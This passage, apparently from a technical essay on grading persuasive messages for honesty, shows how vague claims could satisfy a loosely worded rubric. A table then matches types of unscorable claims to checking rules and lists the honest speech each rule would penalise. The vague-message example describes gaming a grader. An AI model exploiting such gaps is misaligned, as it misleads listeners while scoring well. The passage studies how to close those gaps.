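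FORK's result depends on how strictly the developer words the rubric. If its four points required only that the message discuss public opinion, traffic and shops, the vague message could cover them all. Its recall would be 100% and its precision would still be 25%, for a score of 40%. The £6 sentence alone gets the same score, so the vague sentences would be worth adding if they made the message any more persuasive.

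### Which rule for which claim

No single rule works well for every type of unscorable claim. The table lists the most suitable rule for each type, along with honest speech that the rule would also penalize.

| Type of claim | Rule that catches it | Honest speech it would also punish |
|---|---|---|
| Unattributed generality | Count it as unsupported, or require each unit to be necessary and correct | A fair summary of a real consensus that the checker fails to confirm |
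| Statistic without a source | Require a named source that contains the number | A correct figure quoted from memory, or from a source the checker can't open |
| Prediction | Require a date and a quantity, then apply a proper scoring rule | A well-reasoned forecast that turns out wrong, or one about the distant future |
| Counterfactual | Restrict the persuader to supplied evidence that includes a suitable comparison | Sound reasoning about a case that nobody has studied |
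| Claim about motives or private facts | Restrict the persuader to supplied evidence | A reasonable inference from someone's behaviour, or true testimony missing from the list |
| Evaluative claim posing as fact | Reward accurate beliefs about the facts it implies | A sincere value judgement from which listeners draw a false factual conclusion |
| Hedge on any of these | Compare the stated confidence with the facts | A polite or cautious phrase that the checker reads as a different probability |
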